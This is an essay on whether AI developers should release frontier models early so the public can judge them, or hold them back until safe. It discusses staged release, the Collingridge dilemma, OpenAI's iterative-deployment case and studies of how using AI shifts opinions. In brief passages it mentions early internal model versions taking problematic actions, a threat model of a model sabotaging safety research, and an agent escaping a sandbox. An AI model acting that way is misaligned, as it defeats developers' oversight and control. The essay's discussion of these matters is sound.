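# Releasing AI early to inform public debate, or waiting until it is safe

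## Background: public release, limited release and internal use

Developers of artificial intelligence disagree about when the public should get access to a new system. Some favour iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems so that developers and society can learn from each one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defended this approach in 2023, arguing that a gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI for themselves and work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". Opponents think a developer should hold a system back until it has good evidence that the system is safe, because some effects of a release are hard or impossible to undo. The dispute is about democracy as well as engineering, because people may be badly placed to say how the law should treat a technology if they have never used it or have come to depend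 on it.

The question became more urgent in late 2026. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news site Axios. According to the report, both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released, and many employees doubt the companies can release them safely. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models (the most capable of their time) for the companies' own use. If that happened, voters and legislators would have to set rules for systems that hardly anyone outside the companies had tried.

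### How a model reaches the public

A frontier model usually passes through five overlapping stages: training, testing, internal use, limited release and public release. A few developers also publish the model itself for download. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models are a convenient example because the company has published dates and reasons for most of the stages.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text. For Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the family, Anthropic used public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, staff save "snapshots" during training and test them, including a version without any safeguards.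 Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, who looked for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and weapons, and for signs that people could lose control of it.

Internal use means the company's own use of a model, including use to build the next one. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. Staff had seen signs during training that the model would be unusually capable, so for the first time they held a 24-hour review before letting colleagues use it widely, to check that it would not damage the company's own computer systems. The model passed, but Anthropic also reported problematic actions by early internal versions and problems in its safety processes that staff found only after they had started using the model. According to Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview, employees were by then using it "heavily"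 for coding and generating data. A model at this stage is already working on real systems, though nobody outside the company can use it.

Limited release gives access only to chosen outsiders. Anthropic's testing had shown that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability could help defenders repair software or help attackers break into it. So on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, the company announced that it would offer the model only to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic noted that its safety policy had not required this restriction.

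Public release makes a model available to anyone who signs up, pays or downloads it. The public got a Mythos-class model on 9 June, fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff did. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that the two products were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects one of these, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5 and released it to vetted partners.

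The arrangement still holds for the versions of 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), all users can have Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The question of whether the company has released the model therefore has no simple answer. Members of the public can use it for most purposes and learn a good deal about what it does at work or in the classroom, but they will not see the abilities that most worry the people who built it.

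In all of this, the model stays on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run. Users send it requests over the internet, and the provider can stop answering them. Anthropic stopped answering within days of launching Fable 5. On 12 June the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both new models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access resumed the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

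A developer loses control over who uses a model when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranked six levels of access from fully closed to fully open, and observed that each step towards openness makes outside research easier and misuse harder to control. People who download a model can weaken or remove its safety controls, and the developer has few ways of knowing what they do with it.

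Model weights can also leak, which ends the protection a staged release offers. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, first on its own servers and later for download, but the weights leaked twelve days after the first stage began. Slower schedules have worked. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms during that time.

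Hosted access is easier to reverse, but not completely reversible. Switching off a server does not delete code the model has already written for users, or undo distillation, in which a rival model is trained on the first model's answers. Anthropic gave distillation as a reason for one of Fable 5's classifiers, because a copied model could spread nearly the same abilities without the safeguards.

### Opinion, informed opinion and deliberation

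People on both sides appeal to what "the public" thinks, or would think if it knew more. That phrase can mean several things. To separate them, suppose the question is whether a company should need government approval before it releases a new frontier model.

Suppose a polling firm telephones two thousand adults to ask them the question, and most say yes. This is public opinion, and it matters politically however much thought went into the answers, because these people vote. Some will have thought about the question for years, while others will have first heard it on the call and might answer differently next month or if the pollster changed a word.

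Suppose a hospital manager also says yes. She has used an AI model every day for a year, has caught it inventing a drug dosage, and knows from her job how regulators approve medicines. Her opinion is informed because it rests on relevant knowledge, some of it from using AI and some from elsewhere. But she formed it on her own. She may never have heard from the owner of a small software firm who fears that only the largest companies could afford an approval process, and she hasn't had to answer his objection.

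Public deliberation, in which people weigh reasons and evidence together before they judge, supplies that missing part. One way to organise it is a deliberative poll. Researchers survey a representative sample and give the participants balanced briefing material. The participants discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the original questions again. In a deliberative poll on approvals, the manager and the software owner might be in the same group. They would have to consider who grants the approval, how long it takes, and what happens when a foreign developer publishes weights without asking anybody. Both might keep their original views but have better reasons for them.

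That procedure does not require anyone to have used an AI model, although the organisers could easily add a session in which everyone tries one. Millions of people can also become skilled users of a chatbot without discussing with other citizens how the law should treat it. So a claim that people need to use AI "before they can judge it" could be true of informed opinion but false of deliberation, or true of only some questions. People who have used a model know more about whether it makes mistakes in their own trade, but it is less obvious that they know more about whether the next model could help someone build a weapon.

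Deliberation also has to happen while a decision is still open. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling reviewed work on "responsible innovation", which calls for developers to invite and listen to a wide range of people early on. They noted a standing criticism that such exercises tend to stay at the margins while the important commitments happen elsewhere, often sooner. The same could happen with AI. A citizens' panel convened on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview could have discussed public release, but Anthropic had already trained the model and had been working with it for six weeks.

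### The Collingridge dilemma

This timing problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a science and technology studies scholar who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know the harms are coming and can still change the technology. These two conditions tend not to hold at the same time.

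The first horn of the dilemma applies early in a technology's life, when few people use it and little depends on it. A government could easily redirect or forbid it then, but no one yet knows enough about its social effects to justify doing so. The second horn applies later, when the effects are plain but control has become, in the words that Genus and Stirling quote from the book, "costly and slow". Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes a shorter version of the first horn: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

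The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a social explanation for why control gets harder. People and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and groups form that have an interest in its continuing. Anthropic's protest against the order of 12 June is a small example. The company's main complaint was that the government had acted on a minor flaw in the safeguards, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) it also objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The government still got its way, which suggests that a hosted model was still fairly easy to control at that point.

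Supporters of early release accept that use will spread before anyone understands the consequences. They are betting that society will still be able to restrict or withdraw the technology once it does understand them. If they are wrong, people will learn what the rules should have been when they can no longer impose them. Those who want to wait keep control while it is easy, but they are also betting that testing, expert study and discussion can teach people enough without the experience of general use. If that isn't enough, they may write rules for a technology they have misunderstood, or go on waiting for knowledge that only use could provide.

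Collingridge thought people could do more than choose between the two horns of his dilemma. As Genus and Stirling read him, much of his advice was about making later correction easier by keeping several technical options alive, not relying on any single one, and preferring many small units to a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. By that standard, how a company releases a model may matter as much as when. They also find in his work some reassurance for people who want to wait, because similar decisions about other technologies can provide the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes, even before anyone has operated the new one.

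The dilemma assumes that society learns about a technology as it spreads. This fits AI awkwardly, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months, giving its staff experience that the public doesn't get. The internal–public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a company uses itself and the best one the public can use. As this gap widens, the people who know most about the technology are increasingly those who own it.

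### What "waiting for safety" can mean

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the industry needed public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release, or withdraw a model from use. A demand to "wait until it is safe" can likewise apply at different stages, and people who use the phrase do not always say which one they mean.

The mildest version of waiting delays only public release. Anthropic did this with Mythos-class models between April and June 2026, and used the time to strengthen the classifiers that later shipped with Fable 5. Such a delay keeps dangerous abilities away from most people who would misuse them. It does little about harm the model might do inside the company, and an Anthropic spokesperson conceded this to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The delay also widens the gap between internal and public models for as long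 as it lasts.

A stricter version also delays internal use, so staff may test the model in closed conditions but not use it for their work. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was a delay of this kind. Such a delay is meant to guard against a scenario Anthropic has described, in which a model with broad access to an organisation's systems tampers with those systems or the organisation's decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research, and so makes serious harm more likely later. However, Anthropic discovered some of the faults in its safety processes only through internal use, so the argument for learning by using a system also has some force within a company.

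In the strictest version, the company delays development by not training the stronger model. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills want companies to stop training new models altogether, and Anthropic told her that it had delayed the pretraining of one recent model to improve security. Not training a model prevents it from leaking or misbehaving, but also from helping anyone. One company's restraint also achieves little if its competitors carry on, which is why OpenAI expected that developers would need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

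A company can delay development and still release models to the public early, although people often treat the two as opposites. It could release the models it already has, in steps and with safeguards, and train nothing stronger until the public has had time to use and debate them.

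## The argument that people must use AI before they can govern it

Supporters of early release think people must use AI before they can govern it, or at least that they will make better rules once they have used it. Citizens do not normally try out a dangerous technology before their governments regulate it. Few voters have run a chemical plant or flown an airliner, and hardly anyone thinks this disqualifies them from having a say in safety law. OpenAI has made this argument for early release repeatedly since 2023, and its version has changed over time.

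### OpenAI's statements from 2023 to 2026

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it wanted to release weaker AI systems before artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It hoped to avoid situations in which people have only "one shot to get it right". A gradual transition, it argued, would let people try the technology for themselves and leave time to adapt the economy and pass regulation. The company also distrusted planning in advance because, it wrote, most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far and the best decisions would depend on the path the technology took.

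Later that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put more weight on personal experience. He told a developers' conference that people should start using AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, "to get a feel for what the world is going to be like". The philosopher Moti Mizrahi quoted and attacked the remark in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023).

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasts two views of how AI progresses. On the "discontinuous" view, AI will pass suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, so developers should practise by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. On the "continuous" view, AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI said it used to hold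 the discontinuous view but had given it up, and cited its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2 as an example of its old thinking.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had been closely involved in that decision, rejected this history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, so it was already practising iterative deployment, and that none of this depended on expecting a sudden leap. He also worried that if the retelling makes the caution of 2019 look foolish, people who urge caution now will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without it the company can "just keep shipping".

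Nobody knew beforehand that GPT-2 would turn out to be harmless. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argued that the point of releasing a model in steps is to test for harm while the developer can still turn it off, and that OpenAI had done that. Altman has since moved partway towards Brundage's account. In *Our principles* (2026), he still called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

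The claim about public judgment is clearest in Altman's recent essays. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he recalled that the company had released early versions of its technology "so that people can form intuitions" and society and the technology could "co-evolve". In April 2026 he wrote that society has to contend with each new level of capability, understand it and work out the way forward together, which "cannot be done in a vacuum". In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compared AI with the car in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wrote that cars became broadly beneficial because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests around them. People worked out most of those rules after they had started driving.

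By the autumn OpenAI was putting more weight on limits. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes these limits as "deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two men want society to decide how large the gap should be. OpenAI therefore wants the public to make at least one very large decision about a kind of AI that nobody has yet used.

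### The argument in six premises

OpenAI has never laid the argument out step by step. To reach its conclusion, it needs six premises:

- Premise 1: Rules for AI should rest on informed public judgment.
- Premise 2: People cannot form that judgment without using AI (the strong form), or they form it better by using AI (the weak form).
- Premise 3: What people learn from today's systems carries over to the systems that need governing.
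- Premise 4: Use informs people's judgment and does not merely accustom them to the product.
- Premise 5: After learning from use, society can still restrict or withdraw the technology.
- Premise 6: The harm done by release in the meantime is tolerable.
- Conclusion: Developers should release AI early and in steps, and should not wait.

OpenAI states Premise 1 openly. In 2023 it called for "public consultation for major decisions", and in April 2026 Altman wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not by AI labs alone.

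Most of the company's wording supports only the weak form of Premise 2. Saying that people "form intuitions" or "get a feel" for AI by using it implies that use adds something, but leaves open whether people can judge AI without it. Altman's remark about a vacuum comes closest to the strong form, but OpenAI's own conduct counts against reading it that way. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) invited comment on how to reorganise the economy for superintelligence before anyone had used it, and received more than 400 responses.

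If people cannot judge AI at all without using it, a government that held AI back until the public had made up its mind would wait forever. If using AI only helps people judge it, that help is one benefit of release to weigh against the harm, and a briefing or an afternoon with the model in a town hall might provide most of that benefit with less harm.

Even the strong form does not by itself justify public release. A company could give a few hundred randomly chosen citizens a month's access to an unreleased model. They would learn what the model is like to use, but not what it is like to live in a society where millions of people use it, every student has it and every employer expects people to use it. To argue from Premise 2 to public release, supporters have to show that this wider experience is the kind that matters for governing AI.

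OpenAI has defended a claim close to Premise 3, but about its own engineers. On the continuous view, the company learns from one model how to make the next one safe, although it conceded in 2025 that such lessons are "useful but not definitive" for future systems. Extending this claim to voters requires the further assumption that the lessons they learn will carry over too. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with small changes between them, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's future models would differ so little. thezvi expected "phase changes", after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the danger, and thought that GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 might each have been one. He still supported iterative deployment for the models of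 early 2025, provided developers also used it to find out when to stop.

OpenAI has given reasons to doubt that progress is smooth. Lehane said a "recent jump in capabilities" was why the company now backed some California bills it had earlier declined to endorse. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* also distinguishes the view that AI is a "normal technology", which society can adapt to with ordinary policy tools, from a school of thought concerned with superintelligence. If superintelligence is a separate case, years of experience with chatbots may be a poor guide to it.

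OpenAI does not defend Premise 4 in any of these statements. Altman's word "co-evolve" gives a reason to doubt the premise, because a society whose values change along with a product may come to approve of the product only because its values changed. In 2025, OpenAI listed "shifts in dominant values and societal norms" among the ways AI could disrupt society, but it did not consider whether its own release policy might cause such shifts.

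The company also mostly takes for granted Premise 5, which is about what legislatures and courts can still do to a product after people have built their work around it. Altman's promise that OpenAI will "learn quickly and course-correct" is only about the company. Lehane was less confident about the premise, and described "a closing window" in which to establish safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it.

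Premise 6 has always come with conditions. In 2023 OpenAI wanted people to work out their preferences while the stakes were "relatively low", and said it would "significantly change" its plans if deployment began to do more harm than good, for instance by helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. Two years later it said it might restrict riskier models to trusted users, or release tools that a model had developed without releasing the model itself. So the argument, as first made, applied to a period that would end. It was easier to accept for the chatbots of 2023 than for the models of late 2026. Constantin reported that in September an AI agent broke out of a sandbox (a closed training environment), and that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models.

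Mizrahi objects that releasing AI early exposes people to harm they haven't agreed to bear. Drug companies test new medicines on volunteers who have given informed consent, and must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. He wanted AI companies to do the same. The comparison is imperfect, because a drug trial shows what a drug does to the people who take it, while many effects of AI appear only when millions of people use it at once, which no group of volunteers could reproduce. Those effects also reach people who never agreed to take part, which makes the problem of consent harder.

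### Three other arguments for early release

People often conflate this argument with three others that reach the same conclusion. OpenAI did so in 2025, when it said that iterative deployment helps it understand safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and puts the benefits of AI into people's hands. These reasons are all distinct from the claim that people need experience with AI to judge it.

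Another argument for early release is that real use exposes faults that laboratory testing misses. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* drew on about two years of experience after the company opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. It reported that misuse had often taken different forms from the ones staff feared most, and that use had revealed weaknesses in the company's tests. This argument depends on developers learning from users, and the public need not learn anything. It would fail if laboratories could find every fault themselves, but Premise 2 would be unaffected. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it.

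Another argument is that institutions need time to adapt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends staged release for this reason. Now that software can imitate a voice, for example, a bank needs warning and a few months to change how it verifies customers over the telephone, but its customers do not need to have cloned a voice themselves. This argument can favour delay as easily as release, and OpenAI has used it both ways. Altman and Pachocki wanted the world to be able to slow frontier development so that society could keep pace. OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, a newsletter about international security, warned that governments which wait for certainty may lose time to competitors who are "learning by doing". The comparison with cars and electricity is also weaker here, because those technologies spread slowly. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* calls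 speed the "one critical difference" between AI and earlier technologies.

People also argue that governments will not act until they can see what AI can do. Lehane's change of mind about the California bills is an example, though it happened inside a company. But legislators can become alarmed by watching a demonstration or reading about an accident, without using AI themselves. Alarm may get a law passed sooner, but it does not make legislators better informed, and they may write a bad law in a hurry.

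### Why experience might be necessary

The best philosophical support for Premise 2 comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014), which argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise. One of her examples is tasting a durian. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, a person who has only heard that the fruit "smells like dead rats", or that people either love or despise it, does not know what it tastes like or how much they would value the taste. Paul calls this kind of learning epistemic transformation. In a passage quoted in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, she writes that it also gives a person new abilities to "imagine, recognize, and cognitively model" similar experiences in future. Some experiences also change a person's core preferences and values, which Paul calls personal transformation.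 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example of both.

Paul (2015) applied the idea to parenthood in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*. People usually decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Paul argues that they cannot know this in advance, so it is not rational to choose either parenthood or childlessness on that basis. If life with highly capable AI is like parenthood in this respect, nobody can picture it well enough to choose or refuse it. This is a stronger case for Premise 2 than OpenAI has made, because it explains why better briefing material would not help.

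Other philosophers think Paul demands too much. Sharadin (2015) replied that people can form reasonable expectations about what parenthood would be like, and that these are enough for a rational choice. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that new experiences usually resemble earlier ones, so people have partial knowledge of them, often enough to estimate how desirable they would be. Someone who has managed an overconfident junior colleague, or followed a satellite navigation system onto the wrong road, already knows something about delegating to AI. These replies seriously weaken the strong form of Premise 2, but they don't refute the weak form, because partial knowledge can still improve with use.

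Paul's argument also applies to only some questions about AI. It is about what an experience is like for the person who has it. That matters when a country decides whether children should have AI companions or whether a machine may tell a patient that she is dying, but much less when it decides who may use a model that can break into computers.

Personal transformation is a problem for Premise 4. Suppose a man opposes AI tutors, lets his daughter use one for two years, and then supports them. He may have learned that they teach well. He may also have stopped caring about the things a human teacher gave her, because he no longer sees them. In the second case his values have changed, and his later judgment does not obviously deserve more weight than his earlier one. In the book, Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally if they ask whether they want to discover what their new life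 and preferences would be. A couple can decide that for themselves, but a society would also be deciding for members who would rather not find out.

*Ethics from Within* (2019), by Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek, uses the case of Google Glass to examine how a technology changes values. Glass was a pair of spectacles with a small display and a camera that Google sold to early users from 2013. Kudina and Verbeek made the Collingridge dilemma harder by adding that people do not know early on how a technology will change the values by which they will judge it. In online discussions of Glass, they found people expressing new meanings of privacy. Most people have no need to decide whether a stranger in a café may record them hands-free until that could happen. Kudina and Verbeek thought that studying such early encounters would let people anticipate changes in values to a modest degree, with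 more evidence than scenarios of the distant future offer.

Google Glass is good evidence for the weak form of Premise 2, since a real device helped people say what they cared about. But few people owned one at the time, and anybody could join an online discussion without having worn it. Google stopped selling the early version in 2015, before much depended on it. If AI could follow the same pattern, people might learn most of what they need to know from a small release and a loud public argument.

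### Cases where people judge without experience

Nuclear weapons are a counterexample to the strong form of this argument. Almost nobody with a view on them has ever controlled one, yet governments have negotiated test bans and a non-proliferation treaty, and citizens have campaigned on every side. Their views do rest partly on the weapons' use, since photographs from Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the testimony of survivors helped people understand what the weapons do. But the experience of a small number of people informed everyone else, and nobody concluded that the public needed wider access to the weapons.

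Capital punishment is similar. People disagree about whether it deters murder, how often courts convict the innocent and whether a state may kill at all. Evidence and moral argument help answer these questions, but personal experience adds little. Watching an execution would affect most people strongly, but it could lead them either to support capital punishment or to oppose it.

Disability is a better example for those who think experience must come first. People without a disability often expect life with one to be worse than disabled people report. A health service that relied on outsiders' guesses could then misjudge which treatments and support are worth paying for. Experience corrects this mistake, which is of the kind Paul describes, about what a life is like from the inside. But legislators can avoid it by listening to disabled people, without becoming disabled themselves. People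 also disagree about how to interpret the reports. Some attribute part of the difference to lowered expectations, while others regard that explanation as an excuse for ignoring what disabled people say. Much the same disagreement could arise over reports from contented AI users.

Testimony worked in all of these cases because the people with experience could freely describe it and others could hear them. Relying on testimony is a problem for AI if the only people who have used the strongest models work for the companies that built them.

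### Whose experience counts

The people a technology affects are often not the people who use it. Google Glass gave the wearer a camera, and the people nearby lost some control over who filmed them. AI screening software may reject a job applicant who never saw it, and an illustrator may lose clients to an image generator he has never opened. Both have experience of AI that matters for its regulation. An hour with a chatbot would add little to that experience, and heavy chatbot users may know nothing about it.

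Rules based only on users' experience would also reflect a self-selected group. People who enjoy a product keep using it, while those who gave it up or refused it on principle are left out. Cooper (2023), in *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*, argued that existing safety processes do not give language models democratic legitimacy, and wanted users to deliberate with other stakeholders about what the models may produce and where companies may deploy them.

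*Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "democratisation" that are often confused. Democratising the use of AI means giving everyone access to it. Democratising its governance means bringing democratic processes into decisions about it, and a public that governed AI democratically might decide to restrict access, perhaps by licensing certain organisations to use high-risk systems for everyone's benefit. Altman's principle of "democratization" includes both as separate requirements. Premise 1 is about governance, which wide access doesn't guarantee, because a company can give everyone a model and still make all the important decisions itself.

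### The objection from commercial interest

A company that sells AI has an obvious reason to believe that people should start using it soon. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, told Nolan that OpenAI's 2025 statement felt like "marketing" and gave the company an excuse to "dump stuff in the real world". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* noted that learning from hands-on use fits OpenAI's commercial strategy. thezvi pointed out that ChatGPT had brought the company a great deal of capital and attention, regardless of what it taught anyone about safety. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that some critics called OpenAI's policy proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Altman answered, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that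 safety rather than business pressure must determine how fast the company moves.

This objection does not show that a premise is false or that the conclusion does not follow. An argument is valid if its premises together guarantee its conclusion, regardless of who makes it or what they earn from it. Part of the case for Premise 2 rests on the work of Paul, Kudina and Verbeek, academics who were not writing to sell AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* sensibly treated suspicion of OpenAI's motives as warranted and the company's economic proposals as worth serious attention.

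Motive matters when other people have to take the company's word for something. Independent researchers can run experiments on Premise 2, but for Premise 6 they depend heavily on the developer, which knows what its model can do and what misuse it has detected, and chooses how much of this to publish. Staff who want a release to go ahead may read doubtful evidence as reassuring without intending to deceive. OpenAI's promise to change its plans when the harms outweigh the benefits has the same weakness, because OpenAI would decide when that had happened. Its pause in September, which it says came "at a real competitive cost", is some evidence that the promise is sincere, but OpenAI itself reported the pause and estimated the cost. Lehane acknowledged in September that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asked Congress to require independent assessment, which would give the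 public a way to check.

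## Experiments on whether using AI changes people's views

People who use AI tend to think better of it than people who don't. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students at a liberal arts college wrote about what had led them to use AI or made them hesitate. Among students whose comments were negative, 69% to 85% had used AI during the semester, compared with 87% to 100% of those whose comments were positive. The figures would look the same whether using AI improved students' opinions of it, as supporters of Premise 2 might hope, or students who already liked the idea of AI were quicker to try it.

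A survey taken at a single moment cannot show whether using AI shapes people's attitudes or their attitudes lead them to use it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which compares AI use with attitudes in American survey data, acknowledges this selection problem. Researchers have two better methods. They can randomly assign who uses AI, so that users and non-users are alike on average beforehand and any later difference comes from the use. Or they can question the same people before and after some of them start using AI. This design, called a panel, shows who was already favourable, but people who choose to try AI may differ from others in ways that would have changed their minds anyway.

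*Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey that asked 5,899 people in Denmark whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweigh the risks. They were asked in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and again in 2024, by which time 1,195 of them had used it. In 2024, 55.7% of these users thought the benefits were greater, compared with 29.3% of non-users. In 2022, the figures for the same two groups were 61.5% and 35.1%. The gap was about 26 percentage points in both years, so using ChatGPT did not create it, although the 2024 survey alone could have suggested that it did.

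### Knowledge, firmness and approval

An experiment can solve the selection problem and still measure the wrong thing. A nurse who uses a chatbot for a month may learn which questions it gets wrong, form her first definite opinion about AI in hospitals, or come to like the chatbot, and any of these could happen without the others.

Premise 2 holds that people judge AI better once they have used it, so the evidence for it should show that users have learned something relevant to the rules. Firmer opinions are weaker evidence. Isaksen and colleagues argue that people must move from uncertainty to a definite view, for or against, before public conversation about AI can become more mature. This is partly right, because people with no opinion are unlikely to take part. But "don't know" is sometimes the right answer, and a month of using a chatbot could make someone confident about questions it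 had taught them nothing about.

Approval alone is not evidence for Premise 2. Learning about AI should make people more favourable if it is better than they expected, and less favourable if it is worse. An advertisement can also make people more favourable. Most of the experiments still measured approval, which a survey can capture in one question, whereas measuring knowledge requires researchers to decide what the right answers are.

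### Working for an algorithm

Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University ran the experiment that bears most directly on views about policy. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises their design, in which people took orders from an AI system instead of using one. In February 2023 they invited 2,375 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 1,502 completed all three stages.

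The workers first said whether they would support a predictive algorithm replacing human officials in various government decisions, such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and how to allocate food stamps. Margalit and Raviv then offered them more work, either cataloguing short texts for $1 or rating comments for $3. The advertisement described the $3 job as suited to people good at seeing the bigger picture. Three days later, the workers who accepted were told which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a named member of staff had chosen them for it. In fact, the researchers had randomly assigned both the job and who was said to have made the choice, and the two jobs were the same task under different names.

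The task contained another experiment. Each worker read eight expert comments and judged how positive or negative they were. Some workers read mostly about the benefits of AI, some mostly about its risks, and others about the future of fashion. Four to seven days later, an apparently unconnected employer sent them a survey that repeated the policy questions. The disguise made workers less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

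People who had an algorithm as a boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into it, but having one did not detectably affect their views on policy. The estimated effect on an index of eight policy questions was between 0.001 and 0.010, depending on the statistical model, and was too small to distinguish from zero. Whether the algorithm had given them the job they wanted made no difference to their policy views either.

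Reading about AI did change their views. Comments about its benefits raised support on the same index by 0.043 to 0.045, more than four times the largest estimate for experience. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read about AI's benefits were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read about its risks were 8 points less likely. Initial sceptics became more favourable after reading about benefits, and initial supporters became less favourable after reading about risks. But the comments hardly affected views on parole or restraining orders, where most people had opposed using AI from the start.

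These results count against the strong form of Premise 2. The workers revised their opinions about AI policy in response to reasons they read in a few minutes. Only 15% were familiar with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched less than three months earlier.

These results are weaker evidence that experience teaches people nothing. Being managed by an algorithm is very different from using a chatbot, and the workers had only a brief encounter with a single decision. The researchers had drawn the outcomes at random, without an algorithm assessing anyone, so the workers could learn how it felt to be judged by an algorithm but not how well one chooses. Some disliked it, and one complained that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally". Paul thinks people can learn what something feels like only by experiencing it, yet the workers did not apply this knowledge to algorithms used by parole boards or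 welfare offices.

### Using ChatGPT for an hour or less

Experiments in which people used a chatbot themselves have usually made them more favourable to AI. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment on 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, recruited through the polling company YouGov. All had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used them. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for these office tasks and told the other 537 not to. The survey typically took 28 minutes.

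Those who had used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to agree that the government should limit some forms of it. They were no more afraid of losing their own jobs than the others were.

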